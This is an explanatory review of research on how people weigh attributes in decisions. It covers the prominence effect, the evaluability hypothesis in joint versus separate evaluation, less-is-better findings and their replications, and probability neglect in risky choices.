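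Suppose 10 people will certainly die under one rescue plan, while under another either no one or 40 people will die, with equal probability. The second plan leads to 20 deaths on average, but its supporters can say that everyone might survive. If people choose it for that reason, they are deciding by something related to safety but accepting more expected deaths, so it would be misleading to say that they put safety first.

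### Choosing whom to help

Safety is less prominent when weighed against other people's lives than when weighed against money. Erlandsson, Lindkvist and colleagues (2020), in *Moral preferences in helping dilemmas expressed by matching and forced choice*, asked people to compare medical projects that differed in one respect, such as whether the patients were children or adults. Participants first matched the projects, usually by filling in a number of patients, and later chose between them. The researchers told them to choose at random if they had no preference, and in the second study gave them a random number generator.

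The table shows the second study's results for the 435 Americans who remained after exclusions. The last column covers only people whose matching answers had favored the first-named group or project, so that option helped fewer patients in the choice they later made.

| First-named project and alternative | Valued both equally in matching | Chose the first-named project | Chose it although it helped fewer people |
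|---|---|---|---|
| Children, adults | 57% | 88% | 83% |
| Women, men | 95% | 82% | 60% (of only 15 people) |
| Runners and dieters, smokers and drinkers | 46% | 83% | 73% |
| Americans, Germans | 81% | 88% | 73% |
| Existing patients, future patients | 15% | 86% | 82% |
| No side effects, small risk of a deadly side effect | 26% | 76% | 59% |
| Survival raised from 0% to 40%, from 30% to 70% | 15% | 46% | 37% |

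When the two projects helped the same number of people, 97 percent chose the one without the deadly side effect. When the safe project helped fewer people, only 59 percent chose it. An earlier study with Swedish students found almost the same result (93 and 59 percent). Avoiding a side effect is therefore a very good tie-breaker, but when it means other patients go untreated, people prioritize it much less often than they prioritize helping children.

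The last row gives a reason not to assume that people always give special weight to a zero. The researchers had expected people to favor patients who would certainly die without treatment. In the Swedish study 79 percent did, but in the American study a slight majority chose the other project. In both studies, most people's matching answers had favored the patients who started with a 30 percent chance.

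The row for women and men has the largest change. Almost everyone wrote that 100 women were worth 100 men, then more than four in five chose the women. Erlandsson and colleagues speculate that people give the most defensible answer each task allows. Equality is the easiest answer to defend in matching, but people can't give it when they have to choose. People who regard the two as equal could also use sex to break the tie, although the researchers had told them to choose at random in that case. When the projects were identical, choices did split almost evenly (47 to 53 percent).

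### Does matching distort what people want?

Perhaps people know what they want, but their matching answers don't reflect it. Erlandsson and colleagues raise the possibility that a person who sees 100 existing patients next to a blank for future patients starts from 100 and adjusts upward, but stops too soon. Suppose she would need 300 future patients to consider the projects equal, but writes 150. When she later chooses 100 existing patients over 150 future ones, she is acting on the same values as before, not giving one attribute more weight because she is choosing. Persson's participants might likewise have started from 1 million kronor and stopped below the price they would actually have accepted.

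Researchers can test this explanation by varying which attribute they leave blank. If people stop too soon, the difference they fill in is too small, so matching exaggerates the importance of the blank attribute. Safety should therefore seem to gain importance in choice when cost is blank and lose it when the number of deaths is blank. Persson always left cost blank, and Erlandsson and colleagues always left blank either the number of patients or their chance of survival, never the attribute they expected to be prominent. Neither study can rule out the distortion.

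Tversky and colleagues varied which value they left blank, and Montgomery and colleagues report that this made no difference to Tversky's results. But Montgomery and colleagues explain that in their own work they left the worse value of the less important attribute blank because this would produce the largest effect. Selart also used blanks on both attributes, but his results give little confidence in matching. The average worth of a point of effectiveness ranged from 0.83 to 3.73 points of pain relief, depending on which value was missing and how large the differences were. Only ten people did each version of the task.

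The clearest sign of distortion is in a problem that Erlandsson and colleagues left out of their main analysis. The problem compared patients from a group of 200 people in need with patients from a group of 1,000. When students filled in the number of patients treated, between 51 and 70 percent gave answers that favored the smaller group. When they filled in the chance of survival, only 15 to 23 percent favored it.

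So matching can distort preferences, at least in some problems. The prominence effect would still exist, because it is a difference between people's choices and their matching responses, and a distortion in matching would be part of its explanation. But the objection matters for policy. Persson concludes that people neglect what the money could have done for other patients. If matching made them give cost too much weight, their choices of the safer treatment may be closer to what they want than their matching responses are.

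### When safety gives way

Safety is most likely to be the prominent attribute when the alternative is to save money and one option removes the harm altogether. But people do not always choose safety over money. In the pandemic-era version of the traffic problem, fewer than a third of people in the role of the treasury chose the program that saved more lives. The results on side effects suggest that people also give safety somewhat less weight when increasing it means helping fewer people.

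Prominence also depends on whose safety is at stake. *When (In)Action Speaks Louder Than Words* (Slovic, 2015) applies the prominence effect to foreign policy, and *Valuing life* (Slovic, 2024) restates the argument. Since the Holocaust, leaders have vowed never again to allow a genocide, but they have repeatedly done little to stop one. In Rwanda in 1994, about 800,000 people were murdered in 100 days while other countries watched. Slovic argues that leaders sincerely value distant lives, but that their own country's security is prominent when they decide whether to intervene.

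A leader's declaration resembles a matching answer in the experiments, where lives count for a great deal, and the leader's decision resembles a choice. The parallel is loose because leaders can make a declaration without giving anything up or specifying how much security they would trade for how many lives. They may simply value distant lives less than they claim.

Slovic describes another cause, psychic numbing, in which each additional life matters less to people as the number at risk grows. In one experiment he cites, people stated how many lives a medical institute would have to save to deserve a $10 million grant. The median answer was 9,000 when 15,000 people were at risk and 100,000 when 290,000 were. These people filled in a number, as in matching, so people can evidently value each life less even when they aren't choosing between options. Numbing could therefore explain some of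 the inaction without prominence.

The closest experimental evidence comes from a choice between helping American and German patients. Most of the American participants valued the two groups equally in a matching task, and 90 percent of those who did then chose the Americans. National security was not at stake and the groups were the same size, so participants used nationality only to break a tie. Still, the result suggests that people who sincerely value foreign lives as much as their compatriots' may put their compatriots first when they cannot help both.

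## Why do people neglect an attribute whose values they cannot judge?

People in the experiments on prominence mostly saw both options at once, so they could easily tell which value was better, for example that 570 deaths are worse than 500. Outside the laboratory, people often see one option at a time, and a figure may mean little without another to compare it with. *The Evaluability Hypothesis* (Hsee, 1996) showed that seeing options separately rather than together can be enough to reverse which of the two people value more.

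### Two music dictionaries

Hsee asked 116 students in Chicago to imagine they were music majors shopping for a secondhand music dictionary and planned to spend between $10 and $50. One dictionary had 10,000 entries and was like new. The other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Students who saw both offered an average of $27 for the larger dictionary and $19 for the smaller one. Other students saw only one dictionary and believed the store had no other. They offered an average of $20 for the larger dictionary and $24 for the smaller one.

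Few students know how many entries a music dictionary should have, so 20,000 makes much the same impression as 10,000 on someone who sees only one of these figures. But a torn cover is unappealing even without another dictionary for comparison. When people see the two dictionaries side by side, they can easily tell that one has twice as many entries as the other.

The evaluability hypothesis concerns pairs of options in which one is better on a hard-to-judge attribute and the other on an easy-to-judge attribute. It states that the hard-to-judge attribute has more influence when people see both options (joint evaluation) than when they see only one (separate evaluation), and that the easy-to-judge attribute has less. If preferences reverse, the option that is better on the hard-to-judge attribute should therefore win in joint evaluation, and the other option should win in separate evaluation.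 A reliable reversal in the opposite direction would count against the hypothesis. The absence of a reversal would not necessarily do so, because people who cared enormously about covers would prefer the clean dictionary in both kinds of evaluation.

In this experiment, one attribute was a number and the other was whether the item was torn, so the result may have arisen because yes-or-no attributes have more influence on people who see one option. Hsee's second experiment used numbers for both attributes. He asked 112 students at the University of Illinois at Chicago to imagine hiring a programmer to work in a computer language called KY. One candidate had written 70 KY programs in the last two years and had a grade point average of 3.0 on the university's five-point scale. The other had written 10 programs and had an average of 4.9. Students who saw both offered the more experienced candidate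 $33,200 a year and the other $31,200. Among students who saw only one candidate, those who saw the more experienced one offered $26,800 and those who saw the other offered $32,700.

Hsee measured how hard each attribute was to judge. After naming a salary, the students who had seen one candidate rated how clear an idea they had of how good each value was, from 1 (no idea) to 4 (a clear idea). The average was 3.7 for grades and 2.1 for experience.

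In both experiments, the evidence for one half of the reversal was weak. A difference as large as the one between the dictionaries in separate evaluation, or between the programmers in joint evaluation, would arise by chance about one time in ten. The evidence is much stronger that the gap between the options changed from joint to separate evaluation, as the hypothesis requires. People valued the larger dictionary at $8 more than the smaller one in joint evaluation, but $4 less in separate evaluation.

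### Making the reversal disappear

If the reversal depends on one attribute being harder to judge than the other, it should disappear when both are equally hard or equally easy. Hsee tested the case where both are hard to judge with two televisions. One scored 90 for picture clarity and 9 for warranty, and the other scored 40 and 18. He told 98 students only that higher numbers were better. Average offers were higher for the clearer television in both joint and separate evaluation, so there was no reversal, though the difference in separate evaluation was too small to be reliable. Hsee then made the warranty score easier to judge by explaining that it was the length of the warranty in months. With this explanation, offers were higher for the clearer television in joint evaluation and for the one with the longer warranty in separate evaluation.

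The same students answered both versions, always in this order, so some may have taken the extra sentence as a hint that the warranty should matter. Hsee avoided this problem in the last experiment by giving the two versions to different people. He asked 202 students what they would pay for a CD changer, a player that holds several discs. One model held 5 discs and had a total harmonic distortion of 0.003 percent, and the other held 20 discs and had a distortion of 0.01 percent. He told all the students that lower distortion means better sound, and he also told half of them that distortion in most CD changers ranges from 0.002 percent (best) to 0.012 percent (worst). Hsee and colleagues report the average prices.

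| Information about distortion | How students saw the models | Better sound, 5 discs | Worse sound, 20 discs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower is better | Both | $228 | $204 |
| Lower is better | One | $212 | $256 |
| Lower is better, plus the range | Both | $222 | $186 |
| Lower is better, plus the range | One | $222 | $177 |

When students weren't told the range of distortion on the market, their preference reversed between judging the models together and judging them separately. When they were told the range, they preferred the model with better sound in both cases. Most of the change came from students who saw only the 20-disc model. They offered $79 less when they could tell that its distortion was close to the worst on the market.

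These results are hard to explain by prominence. The prominence principle could be extended by supposing that people give the most important attribute more weight when they see two options than when they see one. This would explain the results for the dictionaries and the programmers, but not why the reversal disappeared when people were told the range of distortion ratings, since knowing the range gives them no reason to care more about sound.

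The range made a large difference only to the students who had no second model to compare. In separate evaluation, the better-sounding model went from $44 behind to $45 ahead, a change of $89. In joint evaluation, its lead grew by only $12, from $24 to $36. A defender of prominence could reply that the sentence giving the range drew attention to sound and so made it seem more important, but then it should have helped the better-sounding model about equally in both modes.

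Telling people the range of an attribute's values does not remove every preference reversal. Nowlis and Simonson, who studied why price counts for more when shoppers choose, told people the price range of microwave ovens ($99 to $299) and still found that preferences reversed between choosing and rating. Hsee and colleagues reply that shoppers already know roughly what a microwave costs, so the range added little. They also point out that such a wide range may make the $40 difference between the two models look small. People in that experiment saw several products at once in both tasks, so the difficulty of judging a single price probably did not cause the reversal.

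Some older reversals may be due to evaluability, though. People who choose between two gambles look at both, while people who set a selling price tend to think about one gamble at a time. To separate the effect of the task from the effect of seeing one gamble or two, Schmeltzer, Caverni and Warglien (2004), in *How does preference reversal appear and disappear?*, had people choose and set prices both for gambles evaluated separately and for gambles evaluated in pairs. In both tasks, people preferred gambles with more variable outcomes when they evaluated them separately and less variable ones when they evaluated them in pairs, so the classic reversal between choosing and pricing disappeared. This does not explain the prominence effect in problems like the one about engineers, since people who fill in a missing score see both candidates.

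### How much people need to know about a number

Hsee and colleagues also examined what people need to know before a number affects their judgment. They asked 294 students to imagine working in a university admissions office and to rate the potential of a foreign applicant named Jane, from 0 (extremely poor) to 10 (extremely good). Jane had taken an exam in her own country, and the students knew that it was a good measure of potential and that higher scores were better. Each student saw one of four scores. Some also learned the average score, others learned the best and worst scores, and the rest learned nothing more.

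| What students knew | Jane scored 1,100 | 1,200 | 1,300 | 1,400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 5.13 | 5.20 | 5.54 | 5.84 |
| The average is 1,250 | 4.56 | 4.71 | 6.40 | 6.84 |
| Scores run from 1,100 to 1,400 | 3.04 | 3.98 | 6.52 | 8.30 |

Students with no further information gave Jane about the same rating whatever her score, even though they believed the exam measured exactly what they had to assess. Those who knew the average score mainly distinguished scores above it from scores below it. Only students who knew the best and worst scores reliably distinguished all four scores. How easily a person can judge a score can therefore depend on what they know about other scores.

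Experiments in *The Intricate Nature of Evaluability* (2026) qualify this result. People rated scenarios described in positive or negative terms, some with a base rate for comparison and some without. The base rate made ratings depend more on the size of the number, but it did not reduce the influence of the wording. Someone who knows the typical failure rate may still react differently to "95 percent succeed" and "5 percent fail".

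### When less seems better

In the experiments described so far, each option was better than the other in one respect. But in *Less Is Better*, Hsee (1998) found that people can put a higher value on an option that is worse in the only respect that should matter. In one experiment, students imagined buying ice cream on a beach. One vendor put 8 ounces in a 10-ounce cup, and the other put 7 ounces in a 5-ounce cup, overfilling it. In another experiment, they priced sets of dinnerware in a clearance sale. The smaller set had 24 pieces, all intact. The larger set had the same 24 pieces plus eight cups, two of them broken, and eight saucers, seven of them broken, so it had 31 intact pieces.

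| Option | Average price in separate evaluation | Average price in joint evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| 8 ounces of ice cream, cup not full | $1.66 | $1.85 |
| 7 ounces of ice cream, cup overflowing | $2.26 | $1.56 |
| 31 intact pieces and 9 broken ones | $23.25 | $32.03 |
| 24 intact pieces | $32.69 | $29.70 |

Hsee explains that people who see one serving can't easily tell whether 7 or 8 ounces is a lot, so they judge the ice cream against its cup. Likewise, people who see one dinnerware set judge the intact pieces against the size of the set. Strictly speaking, nobody in separate evaluation preferred less to more, because nobody knew the other option existed. Hsee also expects the effect to be weaker among people who can judge the quantity directly, such as ice cream sellers.

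A further experiment shows that giving people a range can also mislead them. Students imagined receiving a going-away gift from a friend and rated the friend's generosity from 0 to 6. For some, the gift was a $45 scarf from a store whose scarves cost between $5 and $50. For others, it was a $55 coat from a store whose coats cost between $50 and $500. The friend who gave the scarf scored 5.63 and the friend who gave the coat scored 5.00. The price ranges let students compare the gift with other scarves or coats, but not with gifts in general. This is perhaps the least clear case of an error, since picking one of the best scarves in the store might be a sign of a generous attitude.

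Vonasch, Hung and colleagues (2023), in *"Less Is Better" in Separate Evaluations Versus "More Is Better" in Joint Evaluations*, repeated the experiments on gifts, ice cream and dinnerware with 403 people. They preregistered the study, committing to their methods and predictions in advance. The table gives the effects in standard deviations, so 0.5 means a difference half as large as the typical spread of the answers. A positive number means a preference for the option with less in separate evaluation, and for the option with more in joint evaluation.

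| Experiment | Separate, 1998 | Separate, 2023 | Joint, 1998 | Joint, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gifts | 0.70 | 0.99 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Ice cream | 0.74 | 0.32 | 0.92 | 0.33 |
| Dinnerware | 0.97 | 0.76 | 0.37 | 0.09 |

The surprising part of the finding held up in all three experiments, though it was less than half as strong for ice cream. The seemingly obvious part, that people will pay more for a larger amount when they can see both options, was much weaker. For the dinnerware, the 95 percent confidence interval ran from −0.05 to 0.23, so people may not have preferred the larger set.

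One of the replication team suggested that the results may not support the supposed mechanism (*Interpreting studies where the main finding replicates but not the control condition*, a 2025 talk at a meeting of the Society for the Improvement of Psychological Science). If people undervalued the larger set only because they couldn't tell whether 31 pieces was a lot, they should have valued it clearly more once they saw that the alternative had 24.

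Evaluability may not be the whole explanation. Many people may dislike owning a set with broken pieces, or not want the trouble of throwing them away. But the hypothesis requires only that the number of pieces have more influence in joint evaluation, and it evidently did. People who saw only one set strongly favored the smaller one, while people who saw both had almost no preference.

### General Evaluability Theory

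In 2010, Hsee and Jiao Zhang broadened the hypothesis into General Evaluability Theory, which is about value sensitivity, or how much a person's evaluation changes when the value of an attribute changes. Value sensitivity can be measured with a single attribute, whereas reversals require two that compete. The students who rated Jane had low value sensitivity when they knew nothing about the exam and high sensitivity when they knew the range.

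According to the theory, value sensitivity depends on three things. The first is the evaluation mode, which is whether people see the options together or separately. A shopper who sees dictionaries with 10,000 and 20,000 entries together will respond to the difference even if she knows nothing about dictionaries. The second is knowledge of reference information, such as the range of exam scores, which lets a person judge a value without seeing another option. The third is whether people have an innate gauge for the attribute. People can tell that a room at 5°C is too cold without comparing it to another room or knowing average temperatures, but they have no similar sense of how large a diamond should be.

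Any one of three things can be enough for people to judge a value: another value to compare it with, reference information, or a feeling of whether it is good or bad. A librarian who knows the usual size of music dictionaries does not need to see two of them, and someone who is already shivering learns little from a thermometer. An attribute is hardest to judge when people have none of these aids.

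An experiment by William Desvousges and colleagues, which Hsee and colleagues describe, comes close to this. People stated how much they would pay to stop migrating birds from dying in uncovered oil ponds. Different groups read that the measure would save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds a year, and the groups' average answers were $80, $78 and $88. Hardly anyone knows how many birds die in a normal year, and nobody has an instinct for the difference between 20,000 dead birds and 200,000. Hsee and colleagues predict that people would respond more to the number if they saw all three versions. They cite a study by Shane Frederick and Baruch Fischhoff in which people who valued several quantities of the same good were much more sensitive to quantity.

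Evaluability may not be the only reason for such flat responses. *When Is More Better?*, an earlier paper with similar ideas, argues that people are less sensitive to magnitude when they go by feeling than when they calculate. Someone who pictures one oil-soaked bird and decides how much to give by how sad it makes her will give about the same amount for any number of birds. She might do so even if she knew exactly how many birds die each year.

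### When the hard-to-judge attribute is lives

In several of the best-known experiments on prominence, people favored the option that saved more lives. They can favor the one that saves fewer when they have nothing to compare it with. Caviola, Faulmüller and colleagues (2014), in *The evaluability bias in charitable giving*, asked 94 Americans how much they would hypothetically donate to charities that differed in lives saved per $1,000 and in administrative costs. One charity spent $600 of every $1,000 on administration and saved five lives with the rest. The other had lower administrative costs but saved less than half as many lives. People who saw only one charity offered an average of $156 if it was the more effective one and $254 if it was the other. People who saw both offered an average of $310 to the more effective charity and $102 to the other.

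Almost nobody knows what it usually costs a charity to save a life, but spending 60 percent on administration sounds like a lot. Every participant knew how many lives the charity saved, so they didn't need to guess its effectiveness from its budget. This makes it less likely that donations were low because people took high administrative costs as a sign of an ineffective charity.

In a second experiment, with 201 people, the number of lives a charity saved had little effect on what people offered when they saw only one charity. Two charities each spent 5 percent on administration, but one saved five lives per $1,000 and the other saved two. People who saw only the charity that saved five lives offered $284, and those who saw only the other offered $316, a difference that chance could easily produce. When people saw the two together, they gave $358 to the charity that saved five lives and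 $60 to the one that saved two.

In the same experiment, administrative costs still mattered in joint evaluation. Caviola and colleagues paired the charity that saved two lives with others that saved five lives but spent more on administration. As administrative costs rose from 5 to 30 to 90 percent, the average donation to the more effective charity fell from $358 to $294 to $241. At 90 percent, the difference in donations between it and the less effective charity was no longer quite reliable. So people seem to object to administrative costs in themselves, rather than using them only as a substitute for something they can't judge. The donations were hypothetical and each group had only about 30 people, but the pattern was similar in both experiments.

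There is similar evidence from medicine. Lemli and Landy (2025), in *Preference reversals in ethicality judgments of medical treatments*, asked people how ethical it would be to fund different cancer treatments, some of which saved more patients while others caused less suffering. People gave more priority to survival when they saw two treatments together than when they saw them one after the other. This is a fairly demanding test, since people who see treatments in sequence can still compare each new one with those they have already read about. Lemli and Landy also describe a study in which people considered where to seek care for themselves. Attributes such as travel distance influenced them more when they saw providers one at a time, while the success rate of the procedure influenced them more when they could compare providers.

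People can also judge the importance of a problem by the wrong comparison. Daniel Kahneman and two colleagues asked people about multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, among the elderly and about cyanide fishing in coral reefs around Asia. People who saw both problems considered the cancer more important, but those who saw only one rated the fishing higher. The researchers explain that people compare a problem with others of its kind. The cancer seems minor for a human health problem, and cyanide fishing seems serious for an ecological one. In the same way, the scarf looks generous because it is nearly the most expensive in the store.

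### What people can justify

A preference reversal shows that the relative influence of two attributes has changed, but not which attribute's influence changed. In the dictionary experiment, the number of entries may have gained influence in joint evaluation, the torn cover may have lost influence, or both. Li and Hsee (2019), in *Beyond preference reversal*, addressed this by varying one attribute at a time in four experiments.

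They argue that an attribute's evaluability matters, and so does its justifiability, meaning whether people believe they should base the decision on it. The number of programs a candidate has written is a proper reason for hiring her but is hard to judge. It had more influence in joint evaluation, as the evaluability hypothesis predicts. Whether she belongs to a minority group that faces discrimination is easy to judge, but most people think they should not base a hiring decision on it. This attribute had more influence in separate evaluation.

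The result on minority status is new and important because evaluability does not explain it. Evaluability can explain why a comparison adds little to the influence of an attribute that is already easy to judge, but not why it reduces that influence. Perhaps people who see two otherwise identical candidates realize that only prejudice could explain rating them differently, while people who see one candidate can tell themselves they have some other reason for a low rating.

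Li and Hsee's account may also apply to some of the original experiments. Many students would feel a little foolish choosing a dictionary by its cover, so the cover may have lost influence in joint evaluation for that reason too. The account is less useful for the CD changers, because sound quality and capacity are both good reasons for buying one, and people do not need the range of distortion ratings to know that. Li and Hsee varied the two properties independently in one of their experiments and found support for both.

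Max Bazerman and colleagues proposed a related explanation, that people feel torn between what they want and what they think they should choose. In a 1992 experiment, people played a homeowner in a dispute with a neighbor over the proceeds from a vacant lot. One settlement gave them $600 and the neighbor $800, and another gave each $500. When people compared the two, 75 percent found the unequal settlement more acceptable, but when they rated settlements one at a time, 71 percent rated the equal one higher. Bazerman and colleagues later suggested that people want to be treated equally but think they should take the larger sum, and that they find it easier to follow their wants when they see only one option.

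The marketing researcher Erica Mina Okada found a similar pattern in shopping. People tended to rate a fun product more highly than a comparable useful one when they saw each alone, but tended to choose the useful one when they saw both. Okada argues that people need to justify having fun, and find this harder when the useful product is also in front of them. People rated the products in one case and chose between them in the other, so the change of task may explain some of the difference.

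Hsee and colleagues find this explanation appealing for disputes about money and fairness but doubt that it works in general. It is often unclear beforehand which attribute people want and which they think they should consider. In the settlement, for example, one could just as well say that people want the money and think they should be fair. For the two programmers, it is hard to say whether grades or experience would be the tempting attribute. The explanation also does not account for why the reversal between CD changers disappears when people learn the range of distortion ratings.

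### Different ways of combining attributes

People may also use different rules for seeing one option and seeing two, even if they can judge every attribute equally well. Hsee discussed one such account in 1996, which assumes that people who see one option judge each value and add up the results, while people who see two judge the difference on each attribute and add up the differences. It also assumes that each extra dollar matters less than the one before, so the first $100 feels like more than an increase from $500 to $600.

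The settlements with the neighbor show how this can cause a reversal. Suppose, for illustration, that the value of a gain is its square root, and that people subtract half the square root of any shortfall relative to the neighbor. In separate evaluation, the unequal settlement is worth √600 − ½√200, or about 17.4, and the equal one is worth √500, or about 22.4, so people prefer the equal settlement. In joint evaluation, people consider the extra $100 by itself, which is worth √100 = 10. They still subtract ½√200, or about 7.1, for the shortfall, because the equal settlement has none and the difference in shortfall is therefore the full $200. This leaves the unequal settlement ahead by 2.9. The $100 difference between the payments added only 2.1 in separate evaluation, because both payments were large, but adds nearly five times as much in joint evaluation.

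More generally, an attribute has less influence in separate evaluation when both options are on the same side of neutral. This could even explain the CD changer results. Students who know the range may treat its midpoint, 0.007 percent, as neutral, which would make one model's distortion good and the other's bad. Distortion would then keep its influence in separate evaluation. But this explanation holds only if students need the range to find the neutral point. That is much the same as saying that they couldn't judge the distortion without the range, so the two accounts are less opposed than they first appear.

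Weaver and Garcia propose a simpler explanation in *The adding-and-averaging effect in bundles of information*. In four studies, they found that people average the parts of an option in separate evaluation and add them in joint evaluation. Suppose an employer values a job at Goldman Sachs at 9 out of 10 and a job at the Railway Credit Union at 5. A résumé that lists both jobs has an average of 7, which is worse than the 9 for Goldman Sachs alone, but a total of 14, which is better.

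Averaging is a natural explanation for the dinnerware result, because the broken pieces lower the average quality of the set. It may explain the result better than evaluability does, since people can understand what 31 intact pieces are and still be put off by the nine broken ones. But averaging does not explain why people pay more for less ice cream in a smaller cup, because the ice cream has no inferior parts to lower the average. It also does not explain why people pay less for a CD changer when they learn the usual range of distortion.

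The CD changer study remains the best evidence that people can neglect an attribute just because its values are hard to judge. The other explanations probably explain some of the remaining reversals, especially those involving fairness, prejudice or broken parts. If an attribute is both hard to judge and easy to justify, as the number of lives saved often is, evaluability and justifiability both imply that it will matter more when people can compare options.

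### Which evaluation to trust

Giving a hard-to-judge attribute more influence does not always improve a choice. Sunstein (2018), in *On Preferring A to B, While Also Preferring B to A*, notes that the experiments do not settle whether either joint or separate evaluation is reliable. Joint evaluation clearly helps with the ice cream, because people who see both servings can tell which is larger. But comparing options can also make people care about differences they will never notice again, a mistake known in later research as distinction bias.

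Hsee and colleagues describe a shopper who compares two pairs of loudspeakers and buys the ugly pair because it sounds slightly better. At home she has nothing to compare the sound with, so she enjoys it no more than she would have enjoyed the sound of the other pair, and she has to look at the ugly speakers every day. She would have chosen better by evaluating each pair separately. Hsee and colleagues limit this argument to decisions whose main purpose is the chooser's own experience. It does not apply to a donor choosing between charities, because the people saved benefit whether or not the donor can tell that five lives is a good number.

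## Do people ignore probabilities?

A risk has at least two attributes: the harm that might happen and the probability that it will. The harm is usually easier to judge. Anyone can tell that a cloud of poison gas over a town would be a disaster, but few people know whether a 1 in 100,000 chance of one is high for a chemical plant. If people judge risks as they judge music dictionaries, those who consider one risk at a time should react to the harm and hardly at all to the probability. They would be ignoring an important attribute of the risk but not the risk itself, and they might even do too much about it.

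### Telling one small risk from another

Kunreuther, Novemsky and Kahneman (2001), in *Making Low Probabilities Useful*, told people how likely a serious accident was at a chemical facility and tested whether they could judge how safe it was. Each person saw only one risk, so this was separate evaluation. Sunstein (2002), in *Probability Neglect*, reports that participants who considered a risk of 1 in 100,000 were willing to pay the same insurance premium, on average, as those who considered a risk of 1 in 1 million or 1 in 10 million. The same was roughly true of risks of 1 in 650, 1 in 6,300 and 1 in 68,000. In each set, the largest risk was about a hundred times the smallest.

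The students who rated Jane's exam score could distinguish all four scores once they knew the best and worst. Everyone already knows that probabilities run from 0 to 1, but these risks are all so close to 0 that knowing the range does not help people tell them apart.

Kunreuther and his coauthors therefore tried comparisons with other risks, such as dying in a car accident. They concluded that people need fairly rich context to judge differences between low probabilities, specifically comparison scenarios that have known probabilities and evoke people's own feelings of risk. To see why a scenario might work better than a bare figure, suppose a resident learns that an accident at the plant is a tenth as likely as a fatal car crash. She may have no clear feeling about car crashes in general, since driving can mean a trip to the shops or a night on an icy mountain road. If she reads a description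 of each drive along with its probability, she can ask herself which drive is more like living near the plant.

According to General Evaluability Theory, seeing two risks together should also help people take probabilities into account, because they can tell which risk is larger. But Sunstein describes several surveys in which the same people considered different probabilities and still gave similar answers. In one, over 40 percent of respondents would pay no more for a much larger reduction in the risk of death. In another, people would pay only 20 percent more for three times the reduction in the risk of a serious injury (12 in 100,000 instead of 4 in 100,000). In a study of hazardous waste, people offered less for larger reductions.

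These surveys suggest that a comparison only partly helps people judge risks. They can see that 12 in 100,000 is more than 4 in 100,000, but they may regard both as small and have no idea how to value either in money. The answers were also hypothetical. Sunstein points out that dangerous jobs tend to pay more and that car prices reflect differences in the chance of serious harm. Wages and prices can reflect small differences in risk even if most people don't notice them, provided that enough buyers and workers do.

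### What people ask when nobody gives them the probability

A participant who reads "1 in 100,000" at least knows that somebody considered the probability relevant. In ordinary life, people often have to think of asking for the probability themselves. In *Active information search and complete information presentation in naturalistic risky decision tasks*, Huber, Wider and Huber (1997) studied what people ask by giving 32 non-students two realistic decisions that involved a risk. Some participants received all the information at the start, as is usual in experiments with gambles. Others received only a short description and could ask for whatever they wanted to know.

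The doctoral thesis *Tracing the Decision Maker* (2005) describes this method, called active information search. A participant may ask any number of questions on any subject. The experimenter hands over answers printed on cards, which stay on the table, and records the order of the questions. The participant stops when she is ready to choose. Unlike an information board, which has a labeled box for every attribute, this procedure does not suggest what to consider.

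In a study described in *High Stakes Decision Making* (Kunreuther, Meyer and colleagues, 2002), only 22 percent of participants asked about probabilities. When participants received precise probabilities without asking, fewer than 20 percent mentioned the word "probability" while thinking aloud. The study had only 32 participants, so 22 percent is at most seven people, and people can think about probability without using the word. This would be weak evidence on its own, but later experiments with the same method have had similar results. According to *Tracing the Decision Maker*, people made little or no use of probabilities in management and economic decisions, and somewhat more use of them in a medical one.

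Most of their other questions were about new alternatives, ways to prevent the harm, and plans for the worst case. The psychologist Oswald Huber uses the term "risk-defusing operator" for an additional action meant to reduce or remove a risk. His *Evaluation-Dependent Representation in Risk Defusing* (2017) gives the example of someone who is thinking of traveling to a country with a contagious disease. She may be content to know that infection is possible, and ask whether there is a vaccine rather than how likely infection is. In one experiment he describes, 83 percent of people attended to the risk by looking for a way to defuse a possible harm, compared with 39 percent who looked for a way to improve their chances of a good outcome.

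The people in these experiments may not have been ignoring probability. A traveler who asks about a vaccine is asking whether she can make infection less likely. If the vaccine is cheap and works well, she doesn't need to know how likely infection would be without it. She would need that figure if the vaccine were expensive or had side effects, or if no vaccine existed. The experiments are therefore good evidence that people do not make risky decisions by collecting probabilities and multiplying, but weaker evidence that they would ignore a relevant probability.

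People may also not ask about probabilities because they don't expect anyone to know them. A manager considering a new product has little reason to think somebody has calculated its chance of failure, whereas the odds of a roulette wheel are easy to find. Huber and Huber (2008) investigated such expectations in *Gambles vs. quasi-realistic scenarios*, and Huber reports that people search more for a risk-defusing operator when they expect to find one. Such expectations might help explain why people ask about probabilities more often in medicine than in business, since patients are used to hearing doctors quote success rates.

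Wilke, Haug and Funke (2008) interviewed 120 people about scenarios from health, ecology, and politics and economics, with risks that ranged from normal to catastrophic and global. The ways of defusing risk that people looked for depended on the type of risk, but even more on the subject of the scenario. One study in *Tracing the Decision Maker* used the method outside the laboratory, in genetic counseling. The people being counseled cared most about outcomes and consequences. They wanted "definite information stated with certainty", which made probabilities awkward to discuss.

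### A tiny chance of losing everything

People who ignore how likely an outcome is may still distinguish between a risk and no risk. Perfors and Van Dam (2018), in *Human decision making in black swan situations*, tested this by giving 519 Americans between 3,000 and 7,000 points, worth 10 cents per thousand, and asking them to choose between two options. The riskier option offered larger gains but a very small chance of losing every point.

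One group chose between a risk-free option with a 50 percent chance of gaining 5 points and a riskier option with about a 1 in 1,000 chance of total loss. For the other group, both options could lead to total loss, with a chance of 1 in 10,000 for the less risky option and 15 times that for the riskier one. In both groups, the researchers set the gains so that the riskier option was better on average for anyone with fewer than 5,000 points and worse for anyone with more.

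The test statistics that Perfors and Van Dam report imply that about 44 percent of people chose the riskier option when the alternative was free of risk, and about 69 percent did when the alternative carried a risk of 1 in 10,000. The most natural explanation is that people noticed whether a risk was present but not how large it was. On this account, a risk counted against an option if the other had none, but if both had one, people treated the risks as equal, even though one was 15 times the other, and chose the option with the larger gains.

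In this experiment, choosing the riskier option was sensible for people with few points. In a second experiment, with 485 new participants, Perfors and Van Dam made the chances of total loss about ten times higher, so that the less risky option was clearly better on average for everyone. By the same calculation as before, and assuming groups of equal size, about 40 percent chose the riskier option when it was the only one with a risk, and about 57 percent chose it when both options had one.

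People also chose a policy for 2,000 plays in a row. Over that many plays, a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing everything on each play becomes an 86 percent chance of losing everything at least once, and a 1 in 10,000 chance becomes 18 percent. People became only slightly more cautious. In the second experiment, those who faced two risks and stuck to one option for all 2,000 plays split about evenly between the options, although the less risky one would have left them about 2,600 points better off on average.

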